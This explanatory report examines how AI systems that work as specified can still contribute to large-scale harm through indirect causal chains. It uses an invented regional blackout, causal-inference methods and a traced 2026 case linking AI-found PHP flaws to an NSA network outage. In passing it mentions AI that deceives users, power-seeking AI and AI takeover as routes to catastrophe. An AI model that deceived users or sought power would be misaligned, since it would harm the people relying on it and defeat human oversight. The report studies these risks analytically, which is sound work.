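# Indirect Causal Chains from Deployed AI Systems to Large-Scale Harm

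## What an indirect causal chain from AI to harm is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could contribute to a disaster even if they did roughly what their makers promised and nobody misused them. The harm would come later, from the way their use combines with power grids, markets, institutions and the habits of people who rely on them. Most research on the dangers of AI deals with systems that misbehave or people who misuse them, but researchers in safety engineering, finance and international relations have all worked on this indirect kind of harm, under several names.

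In an invented example, a region of ten million people uses three AI products from three companies. The first forecasts electricity demand for the grid operator, and its maker promises accuracy within three percent on 99 nights in 100. The second runs household heaters and car chargers when electricity is cheapest. The third plans stocks for fuel distributors to lower their storage costs. All three work as promised. The forecasts are so good that the regulator lets the operator close two reserve power stations. Blackouts become so rare that the stock planner cuts the diesel reserve for hospital generators from six days' supply to two, which is correct based on past data. Then, on a very cold night, the price of electricity drops at two in the morning, and the second product switches on heaters and chargers in a million homes within the same minute. The forecast misses this surge, as its maker's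 promise allows on one night in 100. The grid collapses and takes four days to restart. The hospital generators run out of diesel on the third day, and several thousand people die.

An investigator who then tested each product against its specification would pass all three.

An *indirect causal chain* is a sequence in which an AI system contributes to harm only through later events, such as human decisions or failures of other systems. The forecasting product contributed to harm by making a regulator confident enough to give up the spare capacity that would have kept the region's power on through the night. A *mediator* is an event or condition through which an earlier cause produces a later effect, such as the closure of the power stations or the blackout. A *barrier* is anything that can stop a chain between two steps, such as a check, a reserve or a human override.

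The example is also a *compound pathway*, an indirect causal chain that needs several conditions to hold together, none of them sufficient alone. If the reserve stations had been running, the surge in demand would have caused a tense fifteen minutes in the control room but no blackout, and the hospitals would have outlasted the blackout with six days of diesel. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI governance, likewise recommends examining configurations of several causes that interact over time, rather than asking whether "this model caused that harm". Showing that any one factor was a cause requires separate formal tests.

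The stock planner never touched the grid. It only weakened a barrier that nobody needed until that night. Safety engineers call a condition that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so a hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, uses that distinction and also criticises the popular "Swiss cheese" picture of barriers. In that picture each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and a disaster happens when the holes line up by chance. The problem is the assumption of chance, because holes in different barriers can have the same cause. In the invented region, a long run of reliable power led to both the hole in the generating reserve and the hole in the diesel stock. Multiplying two small probabilities, as though the barriers were independent, would have given far too low an estimate of the risk.

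### Why accidents and misuse leave something out

In 2019, people usually sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses one for harmful purposes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. Policy then focuses on that step too, through guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. Often the causal chain is much longer, so there are more points at which someone could break it.

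Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables made mobilisation a fast, all-or-nothing decision, and on one prominent account this helped to turn defensive moves and uncertainty into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so any harm they did counts as neither accident nor misuse. It belongs to a third kind, *structural risk*, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and surroundings rather than from a single accident or misuse.

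Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations a change in one actor would not greatly reduce the danger, because somebody else under the same pressures would do much the same thing. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents expect that it would, if the criminal were different or the engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

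AI can change people's incentives, and incentives can shape what looks like a technical failure in an AI system. For example, AI might help a state find a rival's missiles and submarines. The rival, fearing for its ability to retaliate, would then have reason to escalate early in a crisis, which could lead to a war in which no AI system took part. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. They had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors.

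Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks into three kinds according to what comes first:

- Prior social causes. Developers have a strong norm of publishing their work openly, for example, which can spread a powerful model before anyone knows its flaws.
- Causes in the AI systems themselves. Kilian's main example is the recommendation algorithm that shifts what people want to see, and through that their politics, though the case for this rests heavily on what is "widely believed".
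- Harmful feedback loops. Companies cut testing to keep up with one another, states invest because their rivals do, and each round gives everyone a reason for the next.

Kilian acknowledges a chicken-and-egg problem, which the hypothetical blackout also has. If the regulator was already under pressure to cut costs, a social cause came before the AI products that seem to start the chain.

A more basic doubt is whether structural risk is a category at all. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat it as a way of looking at any risk. They argue that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, since the Uber crash was partly an accident and also had structural causes. This seems right, and it is a reason to work with indirect causal chains instead, because a label that fits nearly every risk doesn't help to distinguish between them.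 Anyone who claims that a causal chain exists has to name its steps, which critics can then dispute one at a time.

Another dispute concerns blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unforeseeable. In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people are often blamed for accidents, while Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind worried that calling a risk "structural" suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Shah's worry matters because an indirect chain can include someone who should have known better. Byrnes still agreed that the division into accident and misuse fails, and gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries each tell an AI system to win a war, both systems do as they were told, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

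The split is no longer standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three classes: misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks that arise from widespread deployment.

### Four cases at the boundary

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They divide the risks into misalignment, misuse, mistakes and structural risks, and warn that these areas overlap. One case from each area helps show what counts as an indirect causal chain from AI to harm.

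Harm is direct when it comes from a model that deceives its users, for example by confidently giving answers that contradict information it has. The harm may pass through a user's decision, but the deception defeats the user's judgement, so the decision adds no independent cause. A developer could find the fault by examining the model and remove the harm by correcting it.

Crimes committed with a model are harder to classify. A single crime is best treated as misuse, because the criminal's purpose explains the harm and the obvious barrier is to refuse the criminal access. Read literally, though, the definition would make the chain indirect, since a human choice stands between the model and the victim. The case is borderline because many such crimes can also affect everybody else. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how cheap machine-written misinformation could make people distrust what they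 read online, so that a society coordinates badly in a later crisis unrelated to AI. That longer sequence is an indirect chain, even though it begins with misuse.

A faulty update to one product is borderline for a different reason. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The fault is local, and ordinary testing is the right remedy for it. But the amount of harm depends on factors outside the product, such as how many customers rely on it and whether they kept a fallback. Most of the damage may therefore be indirect even though the fault is direct, and an engineer who investigates only the update will not learn why the harm was so large.

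A clear case of an indirect causal chain is one where many AI products each work properly alone but fail together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a paper on the safety of interacting AI agents, describes a population of agents that amplifies a false belief, even though no single agent would spread misinformation by itself. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this problem.

Shah and colleagues define structural harms as those that a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Applied strictly, this definition excludes the invented blackout, because a random delay of a few minutes in the home controllers would have prevented it that night. But the power stations would still have been closed and the diesel low when the next storm came. In any compound pathway, removing one condition prevents that particular disaster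 but leaves the other conditions in place, where they can combine with something else. The older formulation is a better guide to such chains because it concerns the level of risk rather than the prevention of one event.

Official definitions differ on which indirect harms count. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, which include incidents or malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts harm as indirect when software misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the result, and the patient is hurt. This definition would cover many faulty updates but not the blackout, because it requires a deviation from expected performance and there was none. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, has proposed common terms for AI incidents. Its definition in *Name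 it to tame it* is wider and includes harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more systems. The blackout is an AI incident under that definition because use alone can qualify.

### Where in a system the trouble starts

*Systemic risk* is the risk of harm to a whole system, such as finance or a power grid, though the AI Act gives the term its own legal meaning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) identifies systemic risk from AI at four levels.

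1. One model. Many separate products rest on the same general model, which is then their *base model*, and a bias in it turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
2. Several models. Different institutions use models with similar training data or designs, and in a falling market the models all react alike. This is *correlated failure*: failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent.
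3. Model and platform. A recommendation system optimises for engagement and feeds on the reactions it provokes. The paper's most recent example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale.
4. Model and institution. A police force sends patrols where a model predicts crime, the model has learned from biased records, and the bias becomes part of how the force works.

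The first two levels both describe a *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar AI models. An analyst can use the levels to decide where to look, but not to judge how long the causal chain is. The chain in the Grok case is short and close to plain misuse. The blackout belongs at two levels because a million copies of one controller act in the same minute and a regulator relies on a forecast.

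The levels also do not determine how the harm spreads. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish two mechanisms that are easily confused. Several services may fail at once because they share a weakness, or one failure may cause the next, which is a *cascade*. The two can occur together, but simultaneous failures alone do not prove a cascade, and the remedies differ. Using a variety of suppliers helps against a shared weakness but does little for a hospital that fails because it has lost electricity.

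### Three grades of harm

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophic" for very different amounts of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 experts a five-level scale of harm. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Assuming present practice continues, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. It was 16.6 percent for competitive races between developers or states, the most plainly structural of the leading risks. The financial threshold is low for a catastrophe, since one large hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

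This report distinguishes three grades of harm. In a *severe disruption*, such as the invented blackout, essential services fail over a wide area or losses are very large, and thousands of people may die, but the surrounding institutions still work and can repair the damage. A *catastrophe* kills more than a million people or does comparable damage to the functions that keep societies going, but recovery remains possible. A financial loss alone, even above $100 billion, does not qualify as a catastrophe. An *existential catastrophe* is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki recognise three forms: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never rebuild enough, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future.

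Evidence that a chain reaches one grade of harm is not evidence that it reaches the next. If a chain plausibly ends in a week without electricity, extending it to a million deaths requires explaining why reserves, neighbouring regions and improvisation would all fall short. Permanence is even harder to show, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and a society that has not recovered after ten years may yet recover after fifty. The permanent loss of human influence differs from the other grades because it could happen through slow delegation to machines, without any disruption or catastrophe along the way.

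## How to test whether AI was a cause several steps back

The usual way to test whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and philosophers call it the counterfactual test. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the test its best-known form in 1973, wrote that the difference a cause makes "must be a difference from what would have happened without it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes David Hume expressing much the same idea in 1748.

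In the invented blackout, the answer depends on which harm an investigator asks about. The grid would have survived the night without the home controllers. It would still have collapsed without the stock planner, but most of the patients would have lived, so the stock planner helped cause the deaths but not the blackout.

The investigator also has to decide what "without the AI" means. Without its AI forecasts, the grid operator might have used an older statistical method, hired more staff, or guessed. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, describes a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. He might have lived for decades more if he had never smoked, because his risk of heart disease would also have been lower, but only a few years more if chemotherapy had cured the cancer. The sensible comparison is with something somebody could have done, such as buying the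 forecasts but keeping the reserve stations open.

### Two cases that defeat the simple test

*Overdetermination* occurs when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose that ice had brought down the region's main transmission line in the same minute as the surge, and that either event alone would have collapsed the grid. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the blackout, so under the simple test neither counts as a cause, and the blackout is left without one.

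In *pre-emption*, one cause produces an effect before another can. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw clearly caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later without her throw.

Pre-emption is common in structural risk because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued, someone else would often have done much the same thing. A company whose controllers brought down the grid could truthfully say that a competitor was about to sell the same product. That would show that stopping this one company would have done little good, but its product would still have caused the failure. The first point is often more useful for policy.

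Philosophers and computer scientists have repaired the test in several ways. Joseph Halpern's definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts, lets an investigator hold some facts as they actually were while removing the suspected cause. Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Another repair, for overdetermination, defines a cause as a necessary member of some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome. The closed power stations form one such set with the ice and another with the surge, so both the ice and the surge count as causes.

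These repairs matter for AI research because many tools that explain a model's decisions still use the simple test. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) points out that these tools therefore miss both kinds of case.

Each event in a chain may cause the next without the first causing the last. Lewis's definition of causation rules this out, because it counts the first event in a chain of causes as a cause of the last. Douglas Ehring's counterexample is a man who throws potassium salts into a fire. The salts turn the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby, but the salts did not cause the second fire. Likewise, suppose a regulator has already decided to close two power stations and asks a chatbot to write the order. The chatbot caused the order's wording, and the order caused the closure, but the chatbot did not cause the closure. Lewis defended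 his rule against such examples, and philosophers still disagree about it. Whoever is right, anyone tracing harm back to an AI system should check that the feature the AI changed is the feature that mattered at the next step.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

The tests so far show only whether a cause made a difference. Mediation analysis measures how much of a difference it made, and by which route. An AI system can contribute to a harm directly, or indirectly by affecting something in between, called a mediator, which then contributes to the harm.

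In a linear model, each arrow has a fixed coefficient. Let X be 1 if the grid operator uses AI forecasts and 0 if it does not, let M be the reserve capacity closed, in hundreds of megawatts, and let Y be the expected hours of blackout a year. Leaving out everything else that affects M and Y,

M = aX

Y = cX + bM

The direct effect is c. The indirect effect is ab, the product of the coefficients along the path, and the total effect is c + ab.

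Suppose better forecasts by themselves prevent 4 hours of blackout a year, so c = −4. Because the forecasts are good, the regulator lets the operator close 200 megawatts of reserve, so a = 2. Each 100 megawatts closed adds 3 hours of blackout a year, so b = 3. The indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6 hours, and the total is −4 + 6 = 2 extra hours of blackout a year. An engineer who tested the forecasts with the reserves unchanged would correctly report that they prevent 4 hours, even though using them left the region worse off. If the regulator had allowed only 100 megawatts to close, the total would have been −4 + 3 = −1, a net benefit of 1 hour a year.

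The product rule breaks down when the AI and the mediator do harm only in combination, which is what happens in a compound pathway. Here are invented chances of a blackout in one winter:

| | Reserve stations open | Reserve stations closed |
|---|---|---|
| Old forecasts | 1% | 1% |
| AI forecasts | 1% | 10% |

With the old forecasts, operators don't trust the numbers, so they buy spare electricity from their neighbours every evening and the closed stations do no harm. With the AI forecasts, they stop buying it, which is safe as long as the stations are open.

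Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines two effects that are both zero in this example. The *natural direct effect* is the change from introducing the AI while leaving the mediator as it would have been without it. Here that means AI forecasts with open stations. The *natural indirect effect* is the change from setting the mediator to what it would have been with the AI, while leaving the AI out. Here that means old forecasts with closed stations. Yet if the forecasts lead to the closure, the total effect is 9 percentage points, so someone who measured each effect separately and added the results would wrongly conclude that the AI was harmless.

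Pressure to cut costs may lead a regulator both to welcome AI forecasts and to close power stations, in which case the closures don't measure the effect of the forecasts. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) explains that estimates of natural effects rest on assumptions about combinations nobody can observe, such as a region that has the AI but has the mediator it would have had without the AI. The simple product matches these causal definitions only under strong conditions, including linearity and no interaction.

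### The chance that AI caused a particular harm

After a disaster, people usually want to know whether AI caused this one. Epidemiologists face the same question about smokers with cancer, and they often start from the *excess fraction*:

(r1 − r0) / r1

where r1 is the rate of harm with the AI and r0 is the rate without it. If 10 percent of grids with AI forecasts have a blackout in a winter, and 4 percent of grids without them do, the excess fraction is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.10 = 0.6. It is tempting to conclude that any one blackout on an AI-assisted grid has a 60 percent chance of being due to the AI.

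*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that this conclusion needs two assumptions. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that without AI, both groups of grids would have had the same rate of blackouts. Suppose instead that the more fragile half of all grids adopted the forecasts, and that these grids would have had blackouts 8 percent of the time anyway. The proper comparison is then between 10 and 8 percent, and the chance that the AI caused a given blackout drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

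The other assumption is that the AI never prevents a harm that would otherwise have happened. This is a bad assumption for most AI products, since people buy them to prevent things, though it is often reasonable for a poison. Suppose 1,000 grids would have had 40 blackouts without AI and have 40 with it. The excess fraction is zero, but the AI may have prevented 30 of the old blackouts and caused 30 new ones, in which case it caused three quarters of the blackouts that happened. Without this assumption, the excess fraction is only a lower bound on the share of harms the AI caused.

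Courts have often used a related rule, that a doubled risk makes causation more likely than not. That inference is sound if there is no confounding. But, as *The Probability of Causation* (2017) warns, a risk that has less than doubled does not show that causation is unlikely.

An AI system may also bring forward a harm that would have happened later without it. Suppose an old grid would have failed within ten years anyway, but heavy use by AI-controlled heaters makes it fail in the second year. A study that counts failures after ten years would find no excess. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, separate the cases that would not have happened by the end of a study without the exposure from the larger group in which the exposure was needed for the harm to happen when it did. The excess fraction counts only the smaller group. The gap between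 the two groups grows when two routes to harm share a condition. In one of their examples, where every condition is present in 40 percent of people, 6.4 percent of those exposed also complete a second, unrelated route to the disease, but 16 percent do if the two routes share a condition.

But something that changes the date of a harm is not always a cause of it. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, but nobody would say the rain caused the fire.

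A cause can also be necessary without being sufficient. If the blackout rate is 10 percent with the AI and 4 percent without it, and both of Tian and Pearl's assumptions hold, the chance that the AI was necessary for a given blackout is 0.6. For a grid with no AI and no blackout, the chance that adding the AI would have caused one is only (0.10 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or about 0.06. Similarly, a remote cause often turns out to have been necessary for a past harm but is a poor predictor of future ones.

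For a catastrophe that happens once, there are no rates to compare. Climate scientists face the same problem with a single change in the climate. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) explains how to compare the probability of such a change in the actual world with its probability in a world without the suspected cause. The same method could work for AI in principle, but models of how an economy or a state would have developed without AI are far weaker than models of the atmosphere, so r0 is mostly a matter of judgement for the largest harms.

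### Long chains and many pathways

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often point out how much has to go wrong. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier steps have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. This is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios, since added detail makes them more vivid but less probable.

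*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) applies this method to a direct danger, AI systems that seek power against human wishes, and estimates its probability at more than 10 percent by 2070. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks the method is misleading and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50 percent, and got a total of about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74 percent. Anyone who had seen Trump pass four stages should have raised their estimate of his chances in the fifth. Yudkowsky also argues that people forget alternative routes to an outcome and avoid probabilities near one,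 so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of only one plausible route. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That seems fair, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and the mistakes come from the numbers people put in.

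The opposite argument is that many unlikely pathways can add up to a substantial risk. If there are fifty independent ways for AI to contribute to a disaster, and each has a 1 percent chance, the probability that none occurs is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 39 percent. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, similarly argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous, and puts the probability of ruin above 90 percent.

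*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how small overestimates add up in this kind of argument. If each of the fifty pathways has a 0.2 percent chance, the total is about 10 percent instead of 39 percent. If each has a 2 percent chance, the total is about 64 percent. Hardly anyone can tell 0.2 percent from 2 percent by thinking about a scenario that has never happened.

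The two calculations are consistent. A five-step pathway has about a 1 percent chance of occurring if each step has a conditional probability of 0.4, and fifty independent pathways like that give the 39 percent chance that at least one occurs. A sceptic can therefore be right that each pathway is unlikely and still underestimate the combined chance.

Both results depend heavily on how the events are related. If 0.8 is each step's overall probability, and not its probability given the earlier steps, the chance that all five happen could be anything from zero to 0.8. It is close to 0.8 if one underlying condition, such as a long period of cost-cutting, produces every step. This kind of dependence makes a long chain more likely than multiplying the probabilities would suggest.

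Correlation between pathways lowers the chance of at least one disaster. If fifty pathways each have an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 39 percent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that society is fragile, that each pathway then has a 10 percent chance, and that none can occur otherwise. Each pathway still has an overall chance of 1 percent, but the chance that at least one occurs falls to about 10 percent. However, the chance of three or more occurring rises from about 1.4 percent to about 9 percent, and a society may recover from one disaster but not from three together. For compound harm, the chance of several disasters therefore matters more than the chance of at least one.

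Many real estimates combine the two forms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two routes to doom, one through misaligned AI and one through AI that is aligned but cannot be corrected. Both routes first require transformative AI and an AI takeover. The paper correctly adds the two probabilities, because it defines the routes so that they cannot both happen. Treating them as independent would be an error, since preventing the takeover would block both. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to track shared steps like these.

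The choice of which outcome to break down also matters. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists the ways humanity might survive, so doom requires all of them to fail. A catastrophe therefore looks like a long series of failures in that paper, but like one of many possibilities on Soares's account.

### When a remote cause is worth naming

The counterfactual test counts far too many things as causes. If a gardener fails to water the flowers and they die, the gardener's neglect was a cause. But the flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so by this test her failure was a cause too. Lewis accepted this and thought her failure was merely not worth mentioning. Definitions of AI risk can have the same problem. *survey on ai existential risk scenarios* attributed to AI any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying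 or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody had yet built an AI able to prevent it.

Foreseeability is one way to narrow the list. The maker of the stock planner could not have predicted a surge at two in the morning, but it could have predicted that hospitals would some day need more than two days of diesel. It seems right to require foresight only of the kind of harm, because if the exact sequence had to be foreseeable, nobody would ever be answerable for a compound pathway. Foreseeability has more to do with blame than with causation, since a cause that nobody could have foreseen is still a cause. Once the disaster has happened, people can foresee that the same cause might lead to another.

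Another possibility is to name only causes responsible for a large share of the harm. This works badly when several conditions were all needed. If the surge, the closed stations and the low diesel were each necessary for the deaths, removing any one of them would have prevented all the deaths, so each has a share of 100 percent. The shares add up to 300 percent, so a large share for AI doesn't mean a small one for the regulator. The size of the effect is still useful for ruling things out. If removing an AI system would have lowered the chance of the disaster only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, the system hardly deserves a place in the explanation.

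The most useful criterion for policy is whether changing the AI's contribution would prevent the harm, or similar harms later. The answer depends on what would replace that contribution. Banning one brand of home controller achieves little if a competitor's product behaves the same way. A rule that all controllers must start at random times removes the surge regardless of who makes them. Investigators of real cases, such as the technology outages of November 2026, need to specify which change they are considering.

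People's intuitions may not follow any of these criteria. In experiments for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a chain in which the AI consisted of a language model and a separate tool that acted on its behalf, and they rated the tool as more of a cause than the model. Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so courts may also tend to overlook the parts of a system that are further from the action.

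Even a well-chosen list of causes can leave nobody to hold responsible. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, in which a group together causes a harm it could have avoided, but no individual had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. Suppose the grid could have coped with 600,000 heaters starting at once, and a million did. No single household made a difference, because the collapse was overdetermined and would have happened even without that household's heater. The forecasting company knew nothing about the diesel, the fuel distributors knew nothing about the power stations, and the regulator relied on figures that were accurate.

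One response is to hold the whole group responsible, but a loose collection of companies, officials and households cannot make decisions together, so it could not have decided better. Another is to hold the most powerful person responsible and accept some unfairness. This at least gives powerful people a reason to look beyond their own part of the system, though it can also turn into a search for a scapegoat.

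Assigning responsibility beforehand is probably better. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that dividing responsibility among developers, managers, operators, regulators and users can provide effective checks when the roles are clear, but becomes dangerous when there are gaps between them. In the invented region, nobody was responsible for comparing the electricity reserve with the diesel reserve. A law could require the regulator, before it lets a power station close, to find out how long hospitals can last without power. The regulator would then have a reason to ask about the diesel, and would be to blame if it didn't.

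## A traced case: AI-found software flaws and the outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a real chain of this kind led to a failure much smaller than the hypothetical regional blackout, and the people involved have described most of its links. AI tools helped security researchers show how dangerous two flaws in PHP were. About 70 percent of websites use this programming language, and the discovery set off emergency repairs in many countries. Four weeks later, an internal network failed at the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence blamed the repairs. The failure fell far short of a severe disruption, since the agency's intelligence work apparently continued. Although the events are recent and officials have discussed them publicly, it is still hard to say how much of the failure AI caused.

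### How the PHP repairs became an emergency

The chain began without AI in 2024, when the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code, in the first outside audit for years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that the auditors concentrated on the most critical parts because the budget was tight. The audit led to the discovery of one of the two flaws only by accident. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of that flaw while fixing something the auditors had reported.

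PHP's developers suspected that an attacker could use the flaw but found no way to do it, and other problems looked more pressing. They drew up several possible repairs. Each had a drawback, such as breaking software built on PHP, and the small team, which decided by consensus, couldn't choose between them. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, calls the delay "a structural failure". Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, is harsher and writes that officials took no action in 2024. On either account, a barrier failed at the start. If the team had chosen a repair that year, it could probably have released the fix as an ordinary update.

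In 2026 the Foundation helped scan PHP with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. It also got PHP into an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, through which the security firm Calif began an audit on July 30. On August 11 a Calif researcher reported that an attacker really could use the flaw from 2024 to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model played a key role.

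AI contributed knowledge at this link, which is the best supported in the chain. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the flaws had existed for more than a decade, and that the security firm Wiz thinks they went unnoticed because exploiting them took complex technical work, which AI helped researchers to do. The AI-assisted reports made the repair the top priority from August 11 for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked on it through weekends and around the clock. The repair had been stalling since 2024, so it very likely would not have appeared in October 2026 without those reports.

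The patches came out on October 21, a day earlier than planned. Details had leaked the day before, partly because Calif had published a video of its attack by mistake. The Foundation complains that a company called Chainguard then released the fix to its own users early, which let attackers study it while everyone else waited. Some of the hurry was therefore due to human mistakes rather than AI.

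The same day, the NSA (2026) called for immediate patching across the US government and recommended that anyone who couldn't update take the affected system offline. Many did. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, while Scribner puts the number in the dozens, and Forlini mentions government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland. These were the first disruptions in the chain, and they happened because operators shut down their own working websites as a precaution.

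### What happened at the NSA

On November 17, NSANet, the internal network on which NSA staff exchange classified information, went down. The agency called this a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", as Toropin and Tucker (2026) report in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, and added, "That is what has happened at the NSA today." Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote both of Clayton's remarks in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

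Clayton's account has some support. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source familiar with the situation who said the account was correct, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources. These may not be independent confirmations, since the sources could be the same people or repeating what Clayton had said.

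The NSA closed its headquarters to most employees that evening. It staggered arrivals the next day because logging in put the most strain on the network. On November 20, after three days of disruption, a spokesperson confirmed that conditions were normal (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

The two explanations are compatible, because an agency can schedule patching as maintenance. But AI's role in the failure depends on why the NSA took the network down that day. If it would have done so anyway for routine work, the PHP alert may have played no part. If it did so only to install the October patches, the failure would not have happened without the alert and the AI-assisted reports behind it. The NSA gave no further details of the cause.

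Even in the second case, the argument has a gap. AI mainly changed how urgent the PHP repair was, so it contributed to the outage only if that urgency brought the network down. That would be true if the urgency led staff to skip tests they normally run. But if the network was so old that any restart might have broken it, AI at most affected the timing, since the next ordinary update would have carried the same risk.

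Clayton's other interview that day, on CNBC, fits the second possibility better. He talked about outdated "legacy systems" and the trouble of taking systems down and bringing them back up. The timing also fits, because the network failed 27 days after the NSA's own call for immediate patching, which should have left time for some tests.

Matishak adds that it was unknown whether AI or a human had found the vulnerability. Clayton's reference to the October alert suggests the two flaws already described. A developer noticed one of those in 2024, and AI-assisted researchers showed how serious it was in 2026, so both humans and AI contributed to its discovery. However, PHP's security team had published 15 vulnerabilities between July and October, so maintenance affecting PHP could have involved others.

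AI probably contributed to the NSA outage. The evidence is statements from one senior official and some unnamed sources, and nobody outside the agency can tell how much difference AI made.

### Five outages in seven days

Four other large organisations had outages in the same week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected most of the explanations, but the explanation for the air travel outage comes from a contractor's later statement.

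| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365 | A failure during a server upgrade, which Microsoft traced to a "latent defect" in a network fix |
| November 13 | The US air traffic control network | Two incompatible types of router, according to the contractor |
| November 16 | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
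| November 17 | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | NSANet | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA; PHP patching, according to Clayton |

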